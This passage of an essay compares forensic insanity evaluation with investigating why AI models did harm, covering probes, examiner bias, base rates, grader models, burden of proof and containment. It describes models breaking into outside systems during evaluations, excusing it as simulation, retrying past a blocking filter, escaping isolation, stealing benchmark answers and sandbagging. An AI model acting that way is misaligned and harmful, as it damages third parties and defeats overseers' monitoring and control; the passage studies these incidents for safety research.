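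The tools often picked up relevant ideas, but their output almost never included a claim that one thing had caused another, and the transcript usually contained the same ideas. The behaviour in this study was mostly simple, so the tools might help more with a planned deception. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable for noticing things that no other method can, but would treat any claim about causes based on them as only suggestive. They also warn that investigators often take readings after the act, when a model may be representing the fact that it deceived someone even if it never intended to.

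### Brain scans in court

Lawyers sometimes offer scans of a defendant's brain as evidence of what he could understand or control. AAPL accepts that scans can help diagnose some brain disorders, but says they provide no evidence that a defendant met the knowledge test or the control test. It also warns that scans may persuade a jury regardless of their scientific merit.

Most such evidence begins with a difference between groups. Suppose that 1% of people have schizophrenia, and that a brain feature occurs in 30% of people with the disorder and 3% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, 30 with schizophrenia and 297 without it would have the feature, so someone with the feature would have only a 9% chance of having the disorder. The chance would be higher for a defendant who already had symptoms, but much of the evidence would then come from the symptoms. Even a certain diagnosis would not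 show whether the defendant knew what he was doing on the day of the crime, since most people with schizophrenia understand most of what they do.

Morse argues in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability* that brain scans are hard to use against behavioural evidence because interpreting them depends on that evidence. Legal judgments concern beliefs, desires and intentions, and nobody yet knows how the brain produces these. Before a scan can show what someone intended, researchers have to connect brain activity to intention, which they do by studying what people say and do.

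Probes depend on behaviour in the same way, because researchers need labelled examples of lying to train them. But investigators can record a model's internal activity during the act, whereas most scans are taken at another time. They can also change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes, which could provide evidence that the activity causes the behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

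### Testing the methods on liars and honest believers

Researchers could test whether internal measurements can show what a model believed by training two groups of models to make the same false statement. One group would learn the truth and a reason to deny it, while the other would learn the false version and believe it. Both would get the same amount of training on similar documents, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart just by detecting fine-tuning.

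The researchers would confirm what each model believed through indirect tasks, like the French translation, rather than its chain of thought, so that the test didn't favour detectors that read the reasoning. Investigators who didn't know which models were lying would then judge them, some from transcripts alone and others from transcripts and internal measurements. They would have to set the threshold for flagging a lie in advance, and the honest models would face the same accusing questions as the liars.

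If the investigators with internal measurements did clearly better than those who had only read the transcripts, and rarely accused an honest model of lying, the measurements would deserve weight in a case like that of Mythos 5. They would deserve more if weakening the activity that a probe had flagged also made the lying models stop denying the truth. If the measurements gave no advantage, a developer should not use a probe's reading to overrule what the transcript and the reruns suggest.

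## How far examiners agree, and what biases them

Two careful people can interpret the same transcripts, reruns and internal measurements differently. Psychologists have measured how often examiners of human defendants disagree and how much their conclusions depend on who hired them. Comparable figures for people who investigate AI models are scarce.

### Three examiners for each defendant

Hawaii's courts appoint three examiners when a felony defendant's sanity is in question. One works for the state health department and the other two practise independently. They assess the defendant separately. Neither the prosecution nor the defence chooses them, so loyalty to a side is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

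Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini (2013), in *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?*, collected 483 reports on 165 defendants. The examiners were unanimous in 55.1% of cases. Writing for trial lawyers in The Jury Expert (2013), the same researchers calculated that three examiners would agree 31% of the time if they gave the same mix of opinions at random. The real examiners therefore got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

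(0.55 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.35

Statisticians call this measure kappa, and later studies found similar values. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) reports a kappa of 0.39 in a study of 150 Hawaii cases. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* cites a meta-analysis that found a kappa of 0.41 for sanity opinions in general, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.53.

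Disagreement also limits how accurate the examiners can be. When three people split two to one on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. The examiners split in about 45% of the Hawaii cases, so even if the majority had always been right, about 15% of individual opinions would have been wrong. The true figure could be higher, because unanimous examiners can all be wrong.

Examiners agreed about sanity more often when they all diagnosed a psychotic disorder or when the defendant had recently been in a psychiatric hospital, and less often when he had been using drugs or alcohol. They agreed more often on whether a defendant was fit to stand trial, with 71% of panels unanimous. Fitness depends on his present condition, which examiners can observe, but to judge sanity they have to infer his past state of mind. Hawaii's sanity test covers both knowledge and control, and these figures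 don't show which one the examiners disagreed about.

Judges followed the majority of examiners in 91% of cases, so a single examiner's opinion often decided a split case. When judges overruled the majority, they usually found the defendant sane.

### Who hires the examiner

In most American trials, each side can hire its own expert. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk scales. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert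 would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of half the time.

Data from real trials can't establish this as clearly, because lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way. But the experiment measured opinions about risk, not sanity. The effect was stronger on the less standardised of the two scales, so it could be at least as strong for sanity, where examiners have even more room for judgement, though this is a guess.

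The experts seem not to have noticed their own bias. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that even after the researchers sent participants their scores, the participants tended to see bias as other people's problem. Acklin and Velasquez cite surveys in which examiners saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and recommended willpower and introspection as remedies.

Newer results are more mixed. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) cites Canadian studies of real assessments that found a similar effect. It also describes two sets of laboratory experiments that used the same letters from lawyers, but only one set produced the effect.

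In one experiment, 159 German psychologists and psychology students judged an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each believed that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had asked for the opinion. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, though the defence's experts gave the lowest. But the defence's experts put more weight on evidence against the allegation than the alleged victim's experts did. Who hires an expert may therefore affect which facts the expert stresses, even when it barely changes the conclusion. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on the ratings.

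A developer that investigates its own model is in much the same position as an expert hired by the defence. Anthropic's second reading of the Mythos 5 incident was harsher than its first, so self-interest doesn't always determine the conclusion. But the experts in these experiments were not consciously lying, and people acting in good faith can still be biased without noticing it. Outside researchers have interests too, since a scheming model attracts more attention than a confused one.

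Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving AI investigators the same transcripts and telling half of them that the developer had commissioned the work and the other half that a group campaigning for stricter regulation had.

### METR's access and terms

METR has come closest to being an equivalent of Hawaii's court-appointed examiners, although no court appoints it and each company decides what to show it. In July 2026, according to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst ones. Ideally, independent researchers would run these investigations or at least review them.

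METR's terms with Anthropic have varied from job to job. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could use the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR (2026) accepted the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2.

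Anthropic could veto publication of the October review of its risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could remove only information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended on the removed material.

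METR did disagree with Anthropic on some points in these reviews. In November it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which Anthropic denied. In March, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. It also admitted that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

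METR can receive confidential information from Anthropic employees for its investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. It can also read transcripts from outside the incident period, which should help it judge whether the behaviour was unusual. The investigation can continue beyond the first eight weeks only if both parties consent.

METR has completed one such investigation at another company. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices without payment. It reconstructed the motive somewhat differently, concluding that the agents wanted to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked. It also found that 7% of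 the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An investigator who sees only the transcripts a company hands over might be unable to detect the spoofing.

Working unpaid removes one source of bias but leaves others. Otzipka and Volbert list both financial dependence and a sense of belonging to a team among the causes of allegiance. An outside investigator also needs the company's goodwill to be invited back, so METR could lose access after a hostile report even if it lost no money.

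Anthropic's report on Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK government's exercise appeared alongside an independent report from the institute that ran the exercise. A second examiner helps, but both had a stake in the findings. The institute's standard practice at the time was to give models internet access, so it had an interest in how much of the blame fell on the model and how much on the test.

### Scales and moral judgements

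One response to disagreement is to have every examiner fill in the same form. The psychologist Richard Rogers published the best-known form for insanity cases, the Rogers Criminal Responsibility Assessment Scales, in 1984. The examiner rates the reliability of the defendant's account, any signs of brain disorder, his psychiatric symptoms, and how well he understood what he was doing and could control it. The examiner then follows decision rules to turn the ratings into an opinion on the American Law Institute's insanity test. The publisher's page, PAR's *R-CRAS*, says the scales let an examiner "quantify impairment at the time of the crime."

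A form like this makes examiners less likely to forget a question, which the Maryland reports show they often do. Two other forensic psychologists, Stephen Golding and Gary Melton, largely agreed with Rogers on what an examiner should consider, but they thought the numbers were illusory. A rating of how severe a man's delusions were on the night of a crime is still the examiner's impression. More importantly, no rating can establish how much impairment should excuse him. Deciding whether he lacked "substantial capacity" under the law requires a moral judgement about what society can fairly expect of someone so ill, and a score can make that judgement look like a measurement.

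An example from Acklin and Velasquez shows the danger, although they present it as a success. A 21-year-old man in Hawaii stabbed a visitor to death just after the two smoked methamphetamine. Acklin and Velasquez listed the evidence, weighted it for credibility and relevance, and arrived at a total of −24.83 against the view that he was responsible. They concluded that both the drug he had just taken and an existing psychosis had impaired him. Hawaii law doesn't excuse a defendant for voluntary intoxication, but it can excuse one for a lasting psychosis that began before the intoxication. The court therefore needed to know how much the psychosis alone had impaired him, and a single total can't separate the two causes.

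That total came from a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA developed for intelligence work. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, discards evidence that fits them all equally well, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants use this method, and it did not significantly reduce the influence of the hiring side. A biased examiner can still choose which evidence to enter and how to mark it.

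Researchers in model forensics reason in a similar way, but they can also rerun the model to get new evidence. They can still be biased in choosing which experiments to run.

AI investigators also turn judgements into scores. Anthropic graded its models on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, and someone had to decide what counts as bias and how much is worrying. Elsewhere it rated each model's conduct by colour, from red to green, and called the ratings subjective. The colours are less precise than a numerical score, but readers are less likely to mistake them for measurements.

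### Who may state the conclusion

Congress dealt with a related worry by limiting what experts may say in court. From 1975, the Federal Rules of Evidence let experts give an opinion on the question the jury had to decide. In 1984, after John Hinckley's acquittal, Congress added Rule 704(b), which forbids an expert in a federal criminal trial to say whether the defendant had the mental state the crime or the defence requires. A psychiatrist may describe the illness and its usual effects, but may not tell the jury that the defendant was unable to appreciate that his act was wrong.

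Buchanan (2006), in *Psychiatric Evidence on the Ultimate Issue*, identifies two reasons for the rule. A House of Representatives report argued that nobody has expertise in the legal and moral decision itself, so a psychiatrist is no better qualified to make it than anyone else. The Senate wanted to end the "spectacle" of experts contradicting one another. Judge Learned Hand had made a sharper version of the second point long before, arguing that jurors who knew enough to choose between two experts wouldn't have needed them.

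Lawyers have found ways around the rule, such as asking the expert about a hypothetical person whose history matches the defendant's. Courts have excluded such questions when only one conclusion could follow, but have allowed others that came close to that. Not every state has a rule like this, and Pennsylvania expressly declined to adopt it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the rule further in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), which *Addressing Mental States in Expert Witness Testimony* (2025) summarises. Border officers had found 54 pounds of methamphetamine in Delilah Diaz's car, and she said she didn't know it was there. A government agent testified that most couriers know what they are carrying. The Court allowed the testimony because he spoke about couriers in general, not Diaz. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that a prosecutor would then only have to persuade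 the jury that the defendant was like most people.

AI investigations have no such division of labour. The same team usually gathers the evidence, interprets it and decides whether to call the model misaligned. A developer could separate these steps. Its researchers would report, for example, that Mythos 5 attacked real systems despite many signs that they were real, and that it gave up its original route in later reruns that added an explicit statement that the host was real. Someone else would decide whether the model had been reckless. People who disagreed about whether it was reckless could then start from the same findings.

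### How common the thing is

The agent's evidence about couriers was a claim about a base rate, meaning how common something is in a group. Base rates also determine how much a positive test result is worth. Suppose a test catches 80% of people who are faking an illness and clears 90% of honest people. If *b* is the share of people who are faking, the share of flagged people who really are faking is

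0.8*b* ÷ (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to groups of 1,000 people. The first row uses the rate of malingering that Denney found among American criminal defendants.

| Share who are faking | Fakers flagged | Honest people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 432 of 540 | 46 of 460 | 90% |
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 77% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% |

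The test is equally accurate in every row. When fakers are rare, though, even a test with a small error rate flags more honest people than fakers. An examiner who trusts a flag as much in an ordinary clinic as in a prison will accuse many honest patients of faking.

For AI models, the base rate can be far lower than 1%. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as serious. A test with the error rates above would have raised about 48 million false alarms across all the transcripts. For half its alarms to be right, it could flag only about one innocent transcript in 86 million.

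The same behaviour can be common in a different setting. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) of the British exercise. At that rate, about 68% of the same test's flags would be right. An investigator therefore has to choose the comparison group carefully. The count of known cases may also be too low, since Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident.

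The base rate that matters most for judging motive is the share of alarming acts that turn out to be deliberate, and that figure is missing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten innocent explanations for such an act, but the list was hand-picked, so it can't be used to estimate that share.

Simulations can't supply it either if researchers built them by searching for dramatic behaviour. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their laboratory scene by trying it on particular models, and UK AISI sees methods that search systematically for failures as a key next step. Such searches are a sensible way to discover what can go wrong. But if a model does something alarming by accident in 1% of scenes, a researcher who tries 200 scenes has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. Rerunning the chosen scene would show whether the behaviour was a fluke, but not whether the scene was typical. Readers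 would also need to know how many scenes the researcher had discarded.

### Models that grade models

People can't read millions of transcripts, so other language models do most of the reading. These graders can wrongly accept a model's account of what it was doing. For example, monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation, though they did catch the other incidents. A psychiatrist who believed whatever a fluent defendant told him would make a similar mistake.

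Adding more copies of the same grader is a poor remedy. Three copies of one model might agree on nearly every transcript, with a far higher kappa than Hawaii's examiners, and still all miss the same things. This is a particular worry when Claude reviews transcripts from other Claude models, because grader and subject may share habits from similar training, such as readily assuming that things are simulated. A grader from another developer would be a better second examiner, and people should check a random sample of the transcripts that neither grader flagged.

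Human readers make mistakes in both directions. *Lessons from a Chimp* warns against seeing a schemer in every striking transcript, while Anthropic made the opposite mistake in its first reading of the Mythos 5 incident, accepting an innocent explanation too quickly. A reader's feeling that the answer is obvious is no guide to whether it is correct. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants hired by the defence received a letter giving one side of the story, while those hired by the court received a letter giving both. The defence group found the case easier, by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

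### Safeguards that could carry over

The simplest safeguard is to keep examiners from learning what could sway them. A court could hide which side had hired an expert, and an AI company could replace the names of the model and its developer before investigators read a transcript. Anthropic did something similar when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the rest of the record. The blue team in the auditing game also worked without knowing which models were sandbagging. Blinding seems rarer in investigations of real incidents, and it would be hard after a well-known one because investigators would recognise the story.

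Hawaii's system of several examiners would be easier to copy. It works only if each examiner forms an opinion before hearing the others', which is easy to arrange but can easily be undermined. METR will be a second examiner of the Claude incidents, but it will begin its investigation with access to Anthropic's published conclusions. A stricter design would give two teams the raw records at the same time and have both submit their verdicts before either published.

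Gowensmith and colleagues advise lawyers to make experts "show their work," because the reasons for a disagreement often become clear once each expert explains what he considered and what he inferred from it. AI researchers have adopted this safeguard more readily than any other. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and Lynch and colleagues published theirs. But outsiders can't repeat experiments on an unreleased model.

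Investigators should also publish their disagreements. Hawaii again uses three examiners when it considers releasing someone from hospital after an insanity acquittal. Gowensmith and colleagues followed 43 patients whom the courts released. Within three years, 10 of the 29 patients whom all three examiners had judged ready were back in hospital (34.5%), compared with 10 of the 14 whose examiners had disagreed (71.4%). The numbers are small, but disagreement was a sign of higher risk in this group. If two teams disagree about why a model did harm, a developer that publishes only an agreed compromise may be hiding a similar warning.

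## Does the answer change what should be done?

When investigators disagree about why a model did harm, its developer still has to decide what to do with it. The developer can wait for a better answer or choose a response that works whatever the reason. A diagnosis is worth pursuing only if it could change what the developer does.

### Fixes that depend on the motive

Researchers in model forensics expect a confused model to stop at a simple barrier, and a model that chose to do harm to look for a way around it. Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 incidents provide a rough test of this. Anthropic tested a filter from its coding product that checks each action a model proposes, blocks dangerous ones and gives the model the reason. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those of Opus 4.7, which had more plausibly made a mistake. Anthropic found that once blocked, Opus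 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar again.

That fits the prediction, but the difference may not have mattered much. Mythos 5 made only simple changes to get past the filter, and Anthropic expects the filter would mostly have stopped it too. The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a refusal, but the filter would have refused only 7% of its actions, perhaps because the session looked like an ordinary security exercise. For that model, how well the filter recognised an attack mattered more than how the model reacted to being stopped.

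A diagnosis can also help a developer predict what a model will do elsewhere. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using it to judge whether a model's goals will lead to more extreme acts and whether the behaviour would continue outside the setting where it appeared.

Sceptics object that developers won't withdraw a profitable model whatever the investigators find. According to the post, developers have many options short of withdrawal. A developer could accept a less useful model under stricter monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Even a company racing its competitors has a reason to act, because a model that sabotages research slows the company down. Evidence of a real motive might also persuade managers who doubt theoretical arguments about misalignment. This is a plausible use for a diagnosis, but investigators would have to make a convincing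 case.

### Containing the model whatever its motive

The main reason to contain a harmful tendency without waiting to explain it is that people who lose their data to an AI agent are harmed whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, before it had identified all three incidents it first reported. Its fuller diagnosis came nearly seven weeks later. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off from the internet as intended.

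Containment can fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A model that is trying to get out will test a barrier much harder than one that reaches it by accident, so motive affects how strong the barrier has to be. A developer can ignore motive only by building every barrier for the worst case, which is expensive.

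### How courts separate blame from danger

American courts have given mixed answers to the same question about people. In 1975 a man named Jones tried to steal a jacket from a store in Washington, D.C., a crime that carried at most a year in prison. He had schizophrenia, and the court acquitted him by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital. After more than a year there, he argued that the hospital had to release him unless the government met the stricter rules for detaining other patients.

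In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against Jones. The majority reasoned that a prison sentence reflects what society thinks a crime deserves, but the state may not punish someone it has acquitted. It may hold him to treat his illness and protect the public, and nobody can predict how long recovery will take. By the same reasoning, a patient who had committed a much worse crime could leave within 50 days if he had recovered. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the verdict alone could not justify holding Jones indefinitely. Only one state seems to have required hospitals to release acquitted patients when their longest possible sentence would have ended.

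The Court later set a limit in *Foucha v. Louisiana*, holding that once an acquitted patient is sane again, a state may not keep him in a mental institution indefinitely just because he is dangerous (Papadakis, 1993, *Fourteenth Amendment*).

In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), a man's difficulty controlling himself would support the state's case instead of his own. Michael Crane had exposed himself to two women in one day and threatened to rape one of them. After he pleaded guilty to aggravated sexual battery, Kansas sought to detain him under a civil law for dangerous sexual offenders. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had to prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior," but not a total lack of control. Without that requirement, civil detention could become a way to punish ordinary repeat offenders a second time.

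A finding that a man cannot control himself can therefore prevent his conviction in a state with a control test, but it can also help a state detain him in a civil case. Kansas does not accept loss of control as an excuse in a criminal trial, yet it must prove some loss of control to detain someone like Crane.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, argued that control was the wrong test. In his example, a man with "a will of steel" who believes that every woman he meets is inviting his advances is dangerous because of that belief. Scalia also asked how a judge could explain to a jury how much loss of control was required, and mockingly suggested that jurors might have to find Crane "42% unable" to control himself. His first objection is strong if the only aim is to prevent harm, but the majority also wanted to limit whom the state may lock up for what they might do.

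A developer faces no such limit when it restricts a model, so containment without a diagnosis is much easier to defend for a model than for a person. *Jones* is more useful for deciding when to lift the restrictions. The hospital could release Jones once he had recovered. Similarly, a developer could relax its controls once it had evidence that the cause was gone, but to get that evidence it needs some idea of what the cause was.

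### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who has to prove the point and how convincingly. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides.

Until 1984, a federal defendant only had to introduce some evidence of insanity. The government then had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was sane, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Burden of Proving Insanity* explains. The Act that removed the control test also made the defendant prove his insanity by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable. Suppose jurors think there is a 50% chance that he was insane. They should acquit him under the old rule and convict him under the new one, although they believe the same thing about his mind.

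The same choice arises when a model gets a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Requiring evaluators to prove that the model failed on purpose would favour models that hide their abilities well, but a developer can't strictly prove inability either. A workable rule would require the developer to show that it tried hard enough to bring out the ability. The developer should carry this burden because it has the fullest access to the model and gains from the release.

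The European Union's code of practice takes roughly this approach. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and testers must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. The code's examples of what testers can adjust include computing time, tools and fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute. A developer can meet this standard without showing why a model scored low. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that its rules on the gravest risks would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

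Reporting deadlines under the AI Act also depend on the harm done. According to the law firm BCLP, a company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Few investigations of motive could finish that quickly, so a company would usually have to report an incident before being able to explain it.

Companies also set rules for themselves. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stricter safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. Doubt about a borderline score therefore counted against the developer, though Anthropic itself judged the score. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),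 in force since July 8, includes rules for risk reports and outside review of them. Since April, a trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Outside review makes the developer's burden of proof more meaningful because someone else can decide whether the developer has met it.

Accusing a model of misalignment is different from deciding how tightly to restrict it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that reasonable people will be sceptical of such accusations and want a lot of evidence. That is a sensible standard for a public claim about a model's motives, but a developer may need to restrict the model long before anyone has that much evidence.

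### What each error costs

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how harmful a wrong verdict would be. Suppose a developer adds a simple block and a clearer instruction if it judges a harmful act to be a mistake, but restricts the model heavily and has people approve much of its work if it judges the act to be a misaligned choice. The table gives invented figures for how much worse each wrong verdict is than the right one.

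| Verdict | The act was a mistake | The act was a misaligned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake, so a simple fix | 0 | 90 |
| Misaligned choice, so heavy restrictions | 10 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the act was a misaligned choice, the simple fix has an expected loss of 90*p* and heavy restrictions have an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*). When *p* is above 10%, restrictions have the lower expected loss, so the developer should restrict the model even though the act may well have been a mistake. Criminal courts weigh the errors the other way, treating a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. If it is ten times as bad, jurors should be at least 91% sure before they convict.

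The developer could also investigate first. Suppose an investigation correctly identifies 80% of misaligned choices and 90% of mistakes, which may be optimistic. The next table compares the expected costs, excluding the cost of the investigation.

| Probability of a misaligned choice | Simple fix at once | Restrict at once | Investigate, then follow the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
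| 10% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 27.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

Investigating helps most when the developer would otherwise be torn between restricting the model and applying the simple fix. If the starting probability of a misaligned choice is 50%, the developer should restrict the model at once. Even if the investigators called the act a mistake, there would still be an 18% chance that it was a misaligned choice, which is high enough to justify the restriction. At 1%, the developer should choose the simple fix whatever the investigators find. With these figures, an investigation can change the best decision only if the starting probability is between about 1.4% and 33%.

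A low-cost measure that works whatever the motive can be better still. If sealing off the test environment cost 2 and reliably prevented the harm, it would be the best option in every row except the first. The developer can also restrict a model immediately and investigate while it is restricted, so that a wrong guess means only some lost use. The costs are hard to estimate, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate the harm that a misaligned model could do.

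### What Anthropic changed after its incidents

Anthropic made many of its changes before it had settled on a diagnosis. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes several of them, though by then the company already suspected motivated reasoning and recklessness.

| Change | Announced | How far it depended on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping cybersecurity evaluations | July 30 | Not at all |
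| Stronger isolation, and a monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the task | August 31 | Not at all |
| Prompts that state what is off limits | August 31 | Slightly |
| Monitors that are harder for a model's reasoning to mislead | September 9 | Partly |
| Tests for biased reasoning, including tasks with no permitted solution | September 9 | Heavily |
| More training in when to give up | September 9 | Heavily |

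The new advice on prompts is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The second sentence can be false, as it was for Mythos 5, while the first is a clear instruction whether or not the internet is real. It should help a confused model and give less of an excuse to one looking for a reason to continue.

The diagnosis mattered more for training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in accepting failure and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. It would have had less reason to revisit that choice if it had kept its July view that the incidents were mainly operational failures.

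However, newer models had already improved before Anthropic began to track biased reasoning closely. On its ten-point scale, Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. In simulations based on the incidents, Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Other changes to training had apparently reduced the problem unintentionally.

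Anthropic also looked for causes in training, which didn't require knowing what a model knew during an incident. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which models could earn rewards by cheating. That model attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the company's production models did. Flawed exercises can therefore make a model more dangerous, which is a reason to remove them whatever Mythos 5 believed.

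None of the changes in the table required Anthropic to decide whether Mythos 5 secretly knew that its targets were real or had sincerely convinced itself that they weren't. Anthropic only had to recognise the biased reasoning and the recklessness. But the answer could still affect what the company does next, because its newer models did severe harm only when they said that their surroundings were fake. If they meant it, more realistic tests might show that they behave well when they believe the stakes are real. If it was an excuse, they might find another one, and Anthropic would need to change how the models respond to risk.

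### Testing the remedies

Researchers could test whether diagnosis is worth the effort by trying remedies on models whose motives they already know. They would use pairs of models that commit the same harmful act for different reasons, such as the proposed pair that sends $500 to the wrong address. Both models in a pair would get the same clearer instruction, filter and extra training, one at a time. If every remedy worked about equally well on both, developers would have little reason to find out why a model had done harm.

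If the remedies worked differently, researchers would still need to test whether real investigations are accurate enough to help. They could give one team a full forensic report on a harmful act and another team only the transcript, then have each team choose how to respond. Both teams would have the same budget, with the cost of the report deducted from the first team's. The researchers would then run the models in new situations and measure how much harm the models did and how much useful work the restrictions prevented. If the team with the report did no better, developers should spend the money on containment instead.
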